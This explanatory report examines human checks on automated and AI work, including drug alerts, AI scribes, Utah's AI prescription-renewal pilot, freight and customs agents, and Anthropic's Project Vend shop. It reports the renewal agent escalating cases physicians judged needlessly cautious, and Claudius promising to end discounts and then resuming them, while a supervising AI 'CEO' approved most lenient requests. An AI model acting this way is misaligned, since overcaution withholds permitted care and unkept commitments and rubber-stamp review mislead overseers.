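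Scanning probably contributed little to the last result. The electronic record takes orders directly from the prescribing system, so nobody has to copy them out, and removing that handoff eliminated the copying errors. The study design also can't separate the effects of the two technologies from those of other changes at the hospital over the same period.

Other hospitals have had mixed results. *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings* (Mahmoud, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2025) cites four systematic reviews, which suggest that barcode scanning may reduce errors of drug, dose, route and patient but does little about timing errors. Results varied considerably between studies, and most of the research is American. Drugs in the United States usually come in single-dose packages, whereas British wards mostly stock ordinary boxes and patients more often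 bring drugs from home, so British staff meet more exceptions when scanning. At all three British hospital trusts chosen for the paper's own study, use of the system varied widely from ward to ward.

Their design has observers watch nurses give drugs on wards with high, medium and low use of barcodes. A panel then compares the software's alerts with what happened to determine which alerts concerned a real error. Unlike a count of scans, this would show how many errors the check stops and how often it interrupts nurses when there is no error.

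Standardizing a conversation can also reduce errors. *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) reports a test of the I-PASS handover method at nine children's hospitals. Junior doctors learned to hand over each patient in a fixed order: how ill the patient is, a summary, a list of things to do, what might go wrong and what to do about it, and a restatement by the doctor taking over. Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, and handovers took no longer.

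This study also compared periods before and after the change, and the hospitals trained and observed their doctors as well as giving them the format, so the format may not explain all of the improvement. But I-PASS fixes only the topics of the conversation and leaves the content open, and one of the topics is what the plan doesn't cover. This difference from a barcode check matters for irregular work. The restatement also requires the receiving doctor to show that she has understood, which is harder to do without thinking than pressing a key.

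### Prescribing software and ignored alerts

Doctors meet fixed checks when they prescribe through computerized order entry, typing orders into software instead of writing them on paper or giving them aloud. *Information technology and medication safety* (van der Veen, 2018) reports that one before-and-after study found that order entry reduced all types of medication error, but it also introduced new ones. Of 1.04 million medication errors reported in the United States between 2003 and 2010, more than 64,000 were related to order entry, including orders for the wrong patient and delays caused by confusing instructions. This count can't show whether the software prevented more errors than it caused.

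Workarounds are common here as well. The Dutch protocol cites a study that described 42 types in order entry, and *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings* lists research on workarounds in health records, infusion pumps and test ordering. Some change who makes the decision. Kuitunen and colleagues mention nurses who found no order for a drug and entered one themselves without first consulting a doctor.

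Prescribing software also warns doctors about drugs that interact dangerously. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 24,849 such alerts in primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals between 2009 and 2011. Prescribers accepted 40% of them, even though the practices had already screened out many unimportant warnings. The researchers reviewed 496 overrides and judged 68% appropriate. The other 32% exposed patients to risks such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure.

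An override rate alone is a poor measure of whether a check is failing, because most of these overrides were good decisions. If 32% of all overrides were wrong, as in the sample, prescribers would have wrongly dismissed about one alert in five. The true figure may be lower, because the sample came from the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often.

Override rates can be much higher. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts in 2020. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27%). According to their recorded reasons, these doctors planned to act on the warning after the alert had closed. To find out whether the check worked, an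 auditor would have to look for the blood test or the changed dose, because the log records only what the doctor intended to do.

One remedy is to warn less often. A trial in nine Dutch intensive care units introduced software that alerted doctors only to drug combinations considered high-risk in intensive care. The units adopted the software at different times in a random order, which makes it easier to separate its effect from general trends. AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs* reports that patients received 12% fewer high-risk combinations. Healthcare Purchasing News' *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (2024) adds that doctors monitored patients better when they couldn't avoid such a combination, and that stays in intensive care became shorter.

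Only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before, and the trial added some alerts in the other four, so it didn't test only the effect of removing them. It does support fitting a check to the place where people use it. A drug combination that would be too risky at home may be acceptable for a patient whose heart rhythm is on a monitor all day, and a general-purpose alert can't account for that monitoring.

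Approval prompts are the parallel for companies that deploy agents. People could make better decisions with fewer prompts, provided someone has worked out which actions are dangerous in their workplace. That is easier in intensive care, where staff give the same drugs repeatedly, than in a company whose agents do something different each week.

### Ambient scribes and the clinician's signature

Ambient scribes have now brought AI directly into this kind of work. They record a consultation and draft the clinical note, which the clinician is supposed to read, correct and sign. Consultations are irregular, and a patient may mention chest pain only when leaving, but the note has a standard form and the signature is a fixed review checkpoint.

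The clinician has a big advantage over the doctor who signs a receptionist's prescription. She was in the room, so she can check the draft against her own memory as well as the form. The advantage shrinks if she signs ten notes together at the end of the day. It is also smaller for omissions than for false statements, because nothing on the screen prompts her to recall what is missing.

Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two AI scribes or to their usual note-writing. Doctors given one of the scribes spent 9.5% less time on their notes than the comparison group, while the other scribe made no clear difference. Doctors reported occasional clinically significant inaccuracies. The trial ran for two months from November 2024, and newer models probably make fewer mistakes.

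The reported inaccuracies are only those that doctors noticed, so they don't show how many remained in signed notes. The 9.5% time saving is also hard to interpret, because doctors could save that much by typing less while still reading carefully, or by barely reading the draft. Similarly, few edits may mean that the draft was good or that the doctor read it inattentively. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would have to compare signed notes with recordings of the consultations and count the errors left in the notes.

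A scribe's errors are also harder to notice than a barcode mismatch. If a nurse scans the wrong drug, the software beeps, but a note that names the wrong knee reads as smoothly as a correct one. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study often missed defects that triggered no warning, and there is no obvious reason why doctors would do better with fluent text. Whoever treats the patient next can't tell from the signature how much of the note the doctor read.

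## Prescription renewal by an AI agent in Utah

In Utah, an AI agent made by the health company Doctronic decides whether to renew a patient's prescription, whereas an ambient scribe only drafts a note for a clinician to sign. In the first phase of the pilot, a doctor approves each renewal before it goes out, but the state plans to reduce doctors' role in stages. The contract, the first results and the letters in which doctors and officials argued about the pilot are public, so readers can follow a single human check from ordinary practice to its planned removal.

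Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend a state rule for one company if the agency in charge of that rule agrees. The office, the state's licensing division and Doctronic signed their agreement in October 2025, and the agent started operating in January 2026.

### One renewal, step by step

Suppose a patient has run out of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, and has no refills left. Ordinarily, she might ask her pharmacist for a renewal, and the pharmacist would contact her doctor's office. A doctor there would approve the request, and the pharmacist would dispense the tablets.

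The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, the signed version despite its title, describes the new route. The patient opens an account on Doctronic's website, and an outside service verifies her identity. She uploads a photo of her pill bottle or its label. The agent reads the drug and dose and compares the name on the label with her verified identity. It then looks her up in Surescripts, a network that holds records of dispensed drugs. If her doctor has changed the dose since the prescription in the photo was written, the agent must escalate the case to a clinician.

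Next, the agent asks her why she takes the drug, whether it works, and whether she has side effects, allergies, new illnesses or other medicines. It also asks whether she has had any blood tests required for the drug. It applies clinical guidelines to her answers and either recommends a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply or escalates the case. It is not allowed to change the dose or start a new drug. In the first phase, a physician reads the case before the pharmacy receives anything. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from an AI and can send it, with any questions, to a Doctronic physician.

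The doctor's approval, the pharmacist's check and dispensing records all existed before the pilot, but the agent has to consult the records every time. The pilot added the identity check, the photo, the label about the AI for the pharmacist, a log of every decision, and another AI model that reviews the conversations. The interview is partly new. Doctors ask such questions too, but Doctronic argues in its proposal that they often renew a prescription without any contact with the patient.

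The agent's renewal therefore passes more formal checks than an ordinary one, but it bypasses the patient's usual doctor, whose office holds her health record. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), such a record may contain a recent kidney test, a new diagnosis or a note that a doctor has stopped the drug, whereas Surescripts shows only what pharmacies have dispensed. The reviewing physician works from the information the agent gathered, so if the patient forgets to mention her new kidney disease, even a careful reviewer may approve the renewal.

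### A list of about 190 drugs

The agent may renew only drugs on a list attached to the contract. The list originally had 192 entries, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptives and vitamin E. It excludes controlled substances, injectables and short courses of antibiotics, and the office says the list also excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

Each exclusion removes a kind of judgment from the agent's task. Without controlled substances, the agent rarely has to work out whether someone is misusing a drug, and without antibiotics it doesn't have to decide whether an infection has cleared. The ban on new drugs and new doses also means the reviewer can check whether a renewal matches an earlier prescription. The state and the company made the task more standard by leaving many of the hard cases to ordinary doctors, without having to change how doctors handle refills.

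The list sorts cases by drug, though, and much of the variation is between patients. The memorandum mentions kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, and liver tests as relevant to statins, which are also on it. It also acknowledges that missing information matters most in treating chronic disease, which is what the pilot is for. The bottle photo a patient sends in can look the same for a 60-year-old whose kidneys are failing as for a healthy 40-year-old.

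Some of the original entries were also odd choices, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and a headache pill containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can be habit-forming. The state has since removed both. A combination drug for coughs and colds was also on the list, although officials say the pilot is for chronic conditions.

Restricting the task limits what the results can show. If physicians agree with the agent about lisinopril, their agreement is weak evidence of how it would handle insulin, which the list excludes because it is injected.

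### Three phases of review

The signed agreement reduces the physicians' part as follows:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision by the agent, after it has taken effect |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5–10% of renewals, once a month |

In the terms used earlier, phase two turns a review checkpoint into an audit checkpoint, and phase three shrinks the audit to a sample.

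An amendment explains why press accounts differ on whether phase one covers 250 patients in total or 250 cases for each class of drug. Under the contract as signed, phase one covered the first 250 patients. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now moves to phase two separately, after pharmacies have filled 250 prescriptions in that group and the office has given its approval.

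Sources also conflict on how much review phase two requires. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check a 10% sample. But the contract requires physicians to review every decision in that phase, and the state's list of changes to the contract doesn't mention this requirement. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) also places random sampling in phase three, so the 10% figure for phase two appears to be a mistake.

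The amendment makes phase one much stricter. Under the original rule, blood thinners could have moved into phase two on the basis of 250 patients who mostly took statins. If the amendment's groups are the nine classes on the drug list, physicians will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before the whole list advances to phase two.

Even 250 cases per group are too few to rule out rare errors. If physicians find no dangerous renewals among 250, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence. If they overlook half of the dangerous renewals, the rate could be as high as 2.4%.

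Reviewing a renewal after the agent issues it is less risky than doing the same for most prescriptions. The patient has usually been taking the same drug at the same dose, so a physician who spots a problem two days later can often still phone her in time. Her history with the drug doesn't protect her if she has recently become pregnant or started another drug that interacts badly with it. The contract sets no deadline for these reviews, though the licensing division says they must happen "soon after" the agent issues the prescription.

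A physician's name stays on every prescription in all three phases, even though in phase three the named physician won't have seen most of them. The licensing division has agreed not to discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber, but patients can still sue. In phase three, the name will therefore show who is answerable, but not whether anyone examined the case. This fits the explanation that legal liability keeps human checks in place.

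### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results for the first five months, all from phase one. Fierce Healthcare and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* report percentages without the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small. The last column below applies the percentages to 1,000 imaginary requests:

| Result | Share | Share of what | Per 1,000 requests |
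| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent recommended renewal | 72% | All requests | 720 |
| First physician agreed | 91% | Recommended renewals | 655 |
| First or second physician agreed | 97% | Recommended renewals | 698 |
| Agent escalated | 28% | All requests | 280 |
| Physician found the escalation appropriate | 69% | Escalated requests | 193 |
| Physician found it overly cautious | 31% | Escalated requests | 87 |

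When the first physician didn't agree to a renewal, it was because they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician then reviewed these cases and accepted about two thirds.

The 97% figure is biased in the agent's favor because the second physician saw only the cases in which the first had hesitated. A second opinion could therefore raise the agreement rate but never lower it. A second physician reading the 655 accepted renewals would presumably have questioned some of them. Two physicians would both accept at most 91% of all the cases.

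In slides for the state's medical board, the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that reviewers agree with the agent as often as they agree with each other. The comparison is reasonable, but it also means that physicians often disagree about the harder cases. It is easy to verify that a renewal matches the old prescription but much harder to verify whether the patient should keep taking the drug, even when the request is neatly structured.

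The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the company needs good results to reach the next phase. The state has commissioned an independent evaluation, but the state's FAQ reported no findings as of late October 2026. An earlier status page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, covers roughly the first three months. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident by then. Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreement cases as "minor-to-moderate" at worst, and outside testers had found possible weaknesses to deliberate attempts to trick the agent. The office also wrote that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

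The lack of reported incidents is mildly reassuring at best. Someone harmed by a drug she has taken for years may not connect the harm with its latest renewal. And as long as physicians approve every case, their approval may be what prevents incidents.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more of the cases in which it was too cautious. The state, however, called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. A tuned agent would have to distinguish the 87 needless escalations from the 193 that physicians thought were right. The results so far would not describe the tuned agent, because they come from the more cautious version.

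The Doctronic contract lists agreement with physicians among its benchmarks but sets no minimum rate. The Utah Department of Commerce set minimums for Legion Health, whose agent renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. Legion needs more than 98% agreement on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, so it can have at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. If the state counts agreement the same way for both companies, Doctronic would miss the 98% threshold whether its rate is 91% or 97%.

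### The Medical Licensing Board objects

On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The signatories wrote that they had learned of the agreement only after the agent was live. They also argued that each refill requires a new assessment of doses, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that without one, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

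The state refused the next day. It said that medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that a physician still reviewed every renewal, so the pilot was "already operating safely at the standard of care". It invited the board to look at the data and help assess later proposals, and the two have since set up a joint working group.

The reply is a good answer for phase one, but much of the objection concerns what happens afterward. The American College of Physicians (ACP) argued in a letter to the board's chair that agreement between the agent and its reviewers doesn't by itself show that the agent is safe to use alone with the full range of real patients.

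In its memorandum of 6 May, the office also responded to the criticism that the agent doesn't have the patient's health record, saying that ordinary renewals often don't get much scrutiny either. In many practices, refill requests go into a queue, and a covering clinician approves them with little individual review of recent tests or changes in health. The office admits that precise national data on this are lacking. It adds that Utah pharmacists may already dispense an emergency refill of an uncontrolled drug without the prescriber's permission, and that telehealth companies renew drugs for patients whose earlier records they usually can't see. Requiring a full record would therefore hold the agent to a standard that several existing channels don't meet.

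The memorandum also includes the case against this comparison. A local pharmacist may know the patient and talks to her in person, and an emergency doctor can examine her. An agent that exchanges text messages with her has neither advantage.

The office recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and ask those who decline for their reasons. It decided not to require this, partly because about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider and many of them could have lost access.

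The office proposed much stricter rules for certain drugs. Before each refill of the blood thinners apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, the agent would have to ask about bleeding, recent surgery and interacting drugs, and escalate if the patient answered yes to any question. The first supply would last 30 days, and a physician would have to see the patient around day 90 and review the treatment twice a year after that. Patients on long-term prednisone, a steroid, would need a visit by day 60 and then every quarter. The office timed these visits according to how each drug can cause harm, and they don't correspond to any handoff in the renewal process. This supports the view that risk can determine where checks go, even in a fairly standardized task.

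The office also proposed deleting a clause in Doctronic's terms of service in which the company claimed that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The state now says that companies in these pilots may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

### What it means to inherit a weak check

The board compares the agent with what a refill review should involve, while the state, in the memorandum, compares it with what a review often involves in practice. Neither has measured how many unsuitable renewals doctors ordinarily stop.

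If doctors often approve refills at a glance, replacing them with an agent may lose very little. The agent's interview might even reveal side effects that nobody in the old process would have asked about. The earlier British finding that 4.9% of repeat prescriptions contain an error also suggests that a doctor's signature isn't an especially demanding standard.

But an agent can match a weak check and still approve many unsuitable renewals. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 requests are unsuitable and that ordinary doctors catch a fifth of them, so 40 go through. If physicians in phase three review 10% of the agent's renewals and catch half of the unsuitable ones they see, they will catch 5% of the unsuitable requests the agent approves. The agent could then match the old process by escalating only 8 of the 50. Regulators could truthfully call it no worse than existing care, even though about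 40 patients in every 1,000 would get a drug they shouldn't. These numbers are invented, but real ones are needed before "as good as ordinary practice" means much.

The agent may also repeat the same mistake for every patient who gives similar answers, whereas doctors in a hundred practices make different mistakes. A single flaw in the agent is therefore more harmful, but it is also easier to find in the records and to correct everywhere at once.

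When an agent is tested by how often physicians agree with it, physicians who approve nearly everything will give a high score to an agent that recommends renewal too readily. A strict pass mark like Legion's doesn't solve this, because lenient physicians make any pass mark easier to reach. Doctronic's physicians questioned 9% of the recommended renewals, so they don't seem to have been approving everything automatically, but it is not known whether they questioned the right ones. The state could find out by planting unsuitable renewals among the real ones and checking whether physicians question them.

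The pharmacist's job also becomes larger. From phase two onwards, the pharmacist is the only person who sees every renewal before the patient gets the drug. The state understandably wants to change pharmacists' work as little as possible, but their usual check now has to make up for the missing approval by a doctor. Under the contract, the rate at which pharmacists send renewals back is tracked. A low rate could mean that the agent performs well or that pharmacists are too busy to check carefully, and override rates for hospital alerts are ambiguous in a similar way.

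### From renewals to new prescriptions

Doctronic's 12 months ended in late October 2026. As of 24 October, the state had announced neither an extension nor a move to phase two in its questions and answers, where it said that any continuation would be a new decision. The federal position is also unsettled. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), points out that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones.

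Utah has expanded the programme. Besides Legion, it has approved August AI for routine refills, Expect Fitness for pelvic floor exercise plans, and Nolla Health for new acne prescriptions. According to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026), these three pilots could eventually run without human review. As of early October, August AI and Expect Fitness hadn't started.

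Nolla's pilot began in September 2026 and is the first of these to let an AI start a drug treatment. A new prescription is less standardized than a renewal because there is no earlier decision to compare it with. It requires a diagnosis and a choice among treatments, both of which Nolla's agent makes from photos of the patient's face and a structured set of medical data.

The state made the task more standard by narrowing it drastically. The agent treats only mild to moderate acne in adults, using only creams and other products applied to the skin. It must choose from treatment plans that people approved in advance. Fixed rules exclude pregnant or breastfeeding patients and those with severe acne. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations. This figure has the same weakness as Doctronic's agreement rate.

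Accounts of the human checks also differ. ASCO AI in Oncology reports that one physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. Physicians then review the next 500 patients' prescriptions daily, after they are issued, and a weekly sample after that. In the state's general description of such pilots, two independent physicians approve every prescription at first, followed by weekly reviews and then monthly audits of at least 10%. A pilot can apply to leave the first stage only if it has at least 95% agreement and no missed exclusions. After a severe adverse event, every prescription goes back to a physician for approval, which works only if the company still has enough physicians available.

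The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it started with refills because "the task is narrow and the safety question is easy to state plainly". It also says it is less willing to test an AI where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. The order in which Utah has approved these agents therefore reflects standardization, ease of verification and reversibility. Acne cream rates well on all three, so success there would be little evidence that an agent could safely start patients on blood pressure drugs, where a mistake can cause a fall or damage the kidneys.

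The health law scholar Michelle Mello has warned of "scope creep", in which companies substantially change an accepted tool with less scrutiny than the tool first received. Utah has so far required a separate agreement for each company and task, which offers some protection. It has also put Mello on its advisory group. In the slides for the medical board, officials asked for help with about 40 more proposals.

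## AI agents in freight, customs and purchasing

Utah's regulators could keep hard cases away from the prescribing agents by leaving them to doctors. Freight companies have less choice, because someone has to deal with a truck that arrives with broken glass in it. Shipping paperwork is among the most standardized in business, but a problem with a shipment can still lead to an argument over the phone.

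### One shipment and its documents

Suppose a chain of shops buys 4,800 European drinking glasses from a wholesaler in Toronto for $12,000. They come in 400 boxes of 12, on ten pallets, and a truck takes them to the chain's warehouse in Chicago for $1,800. Companies send much of the paperwork for such a shipment as electronic messages with a set field for each fact. In North America, for example, a load tender is message 204 and the reply is message 990, whichever companies send them.

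| Document | What it records | A mismatch that a program or person can detect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Load tender, which offers the job to a trucking company | Places, times, weight and price | The price differs from the contract |
| Acceptance | The trucking company's yes or no | No answer arrives before the deadline |
| Status update | Where the truck is and when | Nobody has confirmed the pickup |
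| Bill of lading, the receipt for the goods at pickup | Number and description of the goods | The paper lists ten pallets but the truck holds nine |
| Customs entry | Tariff code, value and country of origin | The value differs from the seller's invoice |
| Proof of delivery, which the warehouse signs | What arrived and when | Fewer pallets arrived than the driver signed for |
| Trucking company's invoice | The amount due | The amount differs from the tender, or there is no proof of delivery |

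Most of these checks compare one field with another, so software can do them instantly. The exceptions are the two pallet counts, which require a person to look at the goods. If the driver signs for ten pallets without counting them, every later document can agree with the bill of lading and still be wrong.

### A waiting charge and some broken glasses

Now suppose the truck arrives for its appointment at 8 a.m., but the warehouse doesn't unload it until 1 p.m. The contract allows two free hours and charges $75 for each hour after that, so the trucking company adds $225 to its invoice. The matching software correctly stops the invoice because the total is $2,025 instead of the expected $1,800, but it can't determine who should pay the extra charge.

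The warehouse manager says on the phone that the driver didn't have his papers until 11. The driver says he handed them over at the gate. After some e-mails, the trucking company offers to accept $100, somebody at the chain agrees, and the accounts department raises the approved amount to $1,900 so that it matches the new invoice. As with the overdue invoice in Suchman's accounting office, the finished file looks much like the file for a smooth delivery. An auditor who has only the file can't judge whether $100 was fair.

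The broken glasses are a worse problem. The warehouse noted two crushed boxes when it signed for the delivery, but a week later shop staff found broken glasses in 15 more. The checks in the table could not have caught this damage because every pallet count was right. The glasses may have broken in Toronto, in the truck or in the chain's own warehouse, and finding out where depends on photos, packing and people's memories.

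If an agent settled these disputes, a reviewer could still step in before each payment, see the exact sum and have a record of it. But the reviewer would have no agreed amount to compare with the proposed one. The chain could let the agent settle anything under $150 by itself, but that limits only the loss per case. An agent that overpaid by $50 in each of 4,000 disputes a year would cost the chain $200,000, even if every settlement stayed under the limit.

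### What freight companies let agents do

C.H. Robinson matches companies that have goods to ship with companies that have trucks. A May presentation by C.H. Robinson (2026) lists agents for quoting, orders, choosing carriers, appointments, tracking, documents and settlement. These cover most of the table, but not customs. A service C.H. Robinson (2025) launched earlier also uses agents to audit invoices. The company's chief executive, Dave Bozeman, told Fortune (2026) that his team maps every process to find waste and then deploys agents. Like the logistics company with 750 invoice templates, C.H. Robinson simplifies its work partly so that agents can do it.

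Its agents for missed pickups are the best-documented example of escalation. They work on shipments that share a truck with goods from up to 20 other customers. When nobody has confirmed a pickup, an agent calls the carrier and asks whether it took the goods. The presentation shows branches for a confirmed pickup, goods that weren't ready, and any other answer, and a step where people handle exceptions. A blank field triggers the call, and software can't miss a blank field. The call itself is harder to check, because if the carrier's clerk looks up the wrong shipment and says yes, the field gets filled and the case leaves the list.

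C.H. Robinson has published several figures about its agents. They now do 95% of the checks on missed pickups, which saves over 350 hours of work a day, and return trips for missed freight have fallen by 42%, according to Rogerson (2026) in *AI helps CH Robinson avoid missed pickups*. FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson deploys a suite of AI agents into Navisphere* quotes the company's technology chief as saying the quoting agent had handled over 1.5 million price quotes. In McKinsey's *Discipline meets disruption*, Bozeman gives a total of more than three million automated tasks.

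These are all company figures, and none is an error rate. "95% automated" means that an agent did the check, which could still have been wrong. The drop in return trips comes closest to measuring quality, but carriers also use the data from these calls to improve their scheduling, so the agents' accuracy may explain only part of the drop. C.H. Robinson also analysed truckload shipments from January 2024 to January 2026 and found statistically significant relationships between the use of two of its agents and better results. That could mean the agents help, or that they mostly get the easier shipments.

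DHL Group (2025) announced that its warehousing division was using agents from the start-up HappyRobot to make appointments, call drivers and coordinate urgent warehouse work by phone and e-mail. HappyRobot adds that agents remind people about unpaid customs duty and freight invoices. If a sensor detects that a shipment of insulin, for example, is too warm, an agent immediately phones the operators and escalates through the levels of response.

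These deployments show that phone calls can be routine work. When a caller asks "did you pick it up?", there are only a handful of possible answers, and the result is entered in a field, much as it would be on a form. The argument about the waiting charge has no such list of answers. DHL's published examples are mostly routine calls, although asking somebody to pay an invoice can easily turn into a dispute about the bill.

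The shipping line Maersk launched an AI customs tool in June 2025 that draws on its large datasets, according to S&P Global (2025). At about the same time, WiseTech, whose software many freight forwarders use, was building agents for customs, tracking and accounting. In customs, unlike the rest of freight, the law specifies who is responsible for the work.

### The licensed broker behind a customs entry

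Importers in the United States can deal with customs themselves or hire a government-licensed customs broker. An individual broker has to score at least 75% on an exam on customs law and procedure. The federal regulation *Part 111—Customs Brokers* (eCFR) allows only brokers to conduct "customs business" on behalf of others. Such business includes preparing documents for US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), even if the preparer doesn't sign or file them.

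Brokers' employees do much of the work without their own licence. The regulation therefore requires licensed brokers to exercise "responsible supervision and control", meaning enough supervision to ensure that employees do the work properly and provide substantially the same quality of service as the broker must. A firm needs enough licensed brokers for the complexity of its work and the skill of its staff. A broker who authorizes an employee to handle customs business is strictly responsible for what the employee does within the job.

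The supervision duty doesn't require a licensed broker to read every entry before filing. The regulation lists 13 factors that CBP may consider when judging whether supervision is adequate, including staff training, written instructions, the volume and type of business, how many transactions customs rejects, whether licensed brokers are available to answer questions, and how often they audit employees' work. Brokers must keep records for at least five years after an entry and produce them within 30 days if the government asks. CBP can suspend or revoke a licence for violations. The law thus establishes who is answerable and makes a later audit possible, but largely lets the broker decide how much to review before filing.

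Applying this to AI takes some inference, because the regulation defines an employee as a person and does not mention software that prepares entries. Some of the factors apply easily to an agent. CBP could look at how often it rejects the agent's entries and how often a licensed broker audits them. It might consider tests of the agent instead of staff training, and the agent's prompts instead of written instructions. Other factors, such as how physically close subordinates are to their supervisor, make little sense for an agent. The broker has a separate duty of due diligence in preparing and filing records, which presumably applies whatever tool produced the draft.

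The rejection rate alone would be a poor guide. The US tariff classifies ordinary drinking glasses by their value per glass and charges a higher rate of duty on cheap ones. If an agent reading the invoice for the Chicago shipment mistook the 400 boxes for 400 glasses, it would calculate a value of $30 per glass instead of $2.50. It would then choose the code for expensive glasses, and the importer would pay too little duty. The entry could easily go through, because the total of $12,000 would still match the invoice and no field would be empty. A broker who looked at the entry and knew what a drinking glass costs would notice the mistake in seconds.

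CBP has started to set limits on AI, but only for companies without a licence. *CBP Ruling Clarifies Customs Business, Addresses AI* (Finn, 2026) describes a January 2026 ruling on a foreign company that ran a platform for importers. One of its tools scanned shipping documents and extracted the data for customs entries, which CBP decided is customs business. Another tool used AI to suggest tariff codes. CBP has allowed unlicensed firms to suggest the first six digits of a code, which are the same internationally, for limited purposes. The remaining digits are specific to the US and determine the duty, and CBP treats suggesting them for use in an entry as a broker's work. In the example, the division by value per glass comes after the sixth digit.

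CBP left open the possibility of allowing a tool that gives only general guidance, operates separately from any brokers' services and carries a meaningful disclaimer. Its reasoning has little to do with AI itself. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg points to a 2009 ruling in which CBP objected to an unlicensed contractor using text-recognition software to extract entry data.

The brokers' trade association has asked U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) for guidance on how closely a licensed broker must check her own AI. According to International Trade Today's *NCBFAA Says AI a 'Natural Evolution,' Brokers Should Maintain Central Role* (2026), the association wants CBP to look at who directs and supervises an entry instead of which tools they use. The association also argues that automated processes need continuous monitoring and that brokers must remain central, a position that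 serves its members. If agents let one broker supervise ten times as many entries, the requirement for a "sufficient number" of licensed brokers, which CBP judges case by case, may become the main limit on how thinly she can spread her attention.

### A shop with few procedures

Freight and customs had standard forms long before AI agents existed. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI safety, took roughly the opposite approach when they gave an agent a shop and let it work out how to run it. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payments in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent, an instance of Claude Sonnet 3.7 named Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Anthropic's employees could request anything at any time, including Dutch chocolate milk and tungsten cubes, both of which they asked for.

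Claudius lost money, and Anthropic reports several of its mistakes. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and the shop's value fell most steeply when it bought a lot of them to sell for less than it had paid. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount. When an employee pointed out that they made up 99% of its customers, Claudius agreed that this was a problem and announced that it would end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It also passed up $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online.

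Some of these mistakes would have been easy to catch in a freight office. A sale below cost can be caught by comparing the price with the cost, but nothing in the shop made that comparison before Claudius made an offer.

For the second phase, the companies added tools and rules that did this kind of thing:

| Addition | Error it could prevent |
| --- | --- |
| The stock list always shows what each item cost | Selling at a loss |
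| Claudius must research price and delivery time before it answers a new request | Low prices and dates it can't meet |
| Customers can pay through a link before Claudius orders | Buying goods that nobody pays for |
| A second agent, the "CEO", must approve financial decisions | Careless discounts |

The companies also still did not let Claudius pay suppliers, so it always had to check with a person before a purchase. This gave people one fixed handoff in an otherwise irregular business.

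Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and that Claudius became much better at finding goods, setting profitable prices and completing sales. The business added machines in New York and London. Anthropic says that forcing Claudius to follow procedures was one of the most effective changes. Prices and wait times increased, but both were now realistic.

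The CEO was much less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half after it arrived, but it approved about 89% of requests for lenient treatment. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled store credits, both of which cost the shop the entire sale. Some of the generosity had probably just shifted from discounts and giveaways to these. The CEO and Claudius sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic notes that they ran on the same underlying model and that the CEO shared many of Claudius's blind spots.

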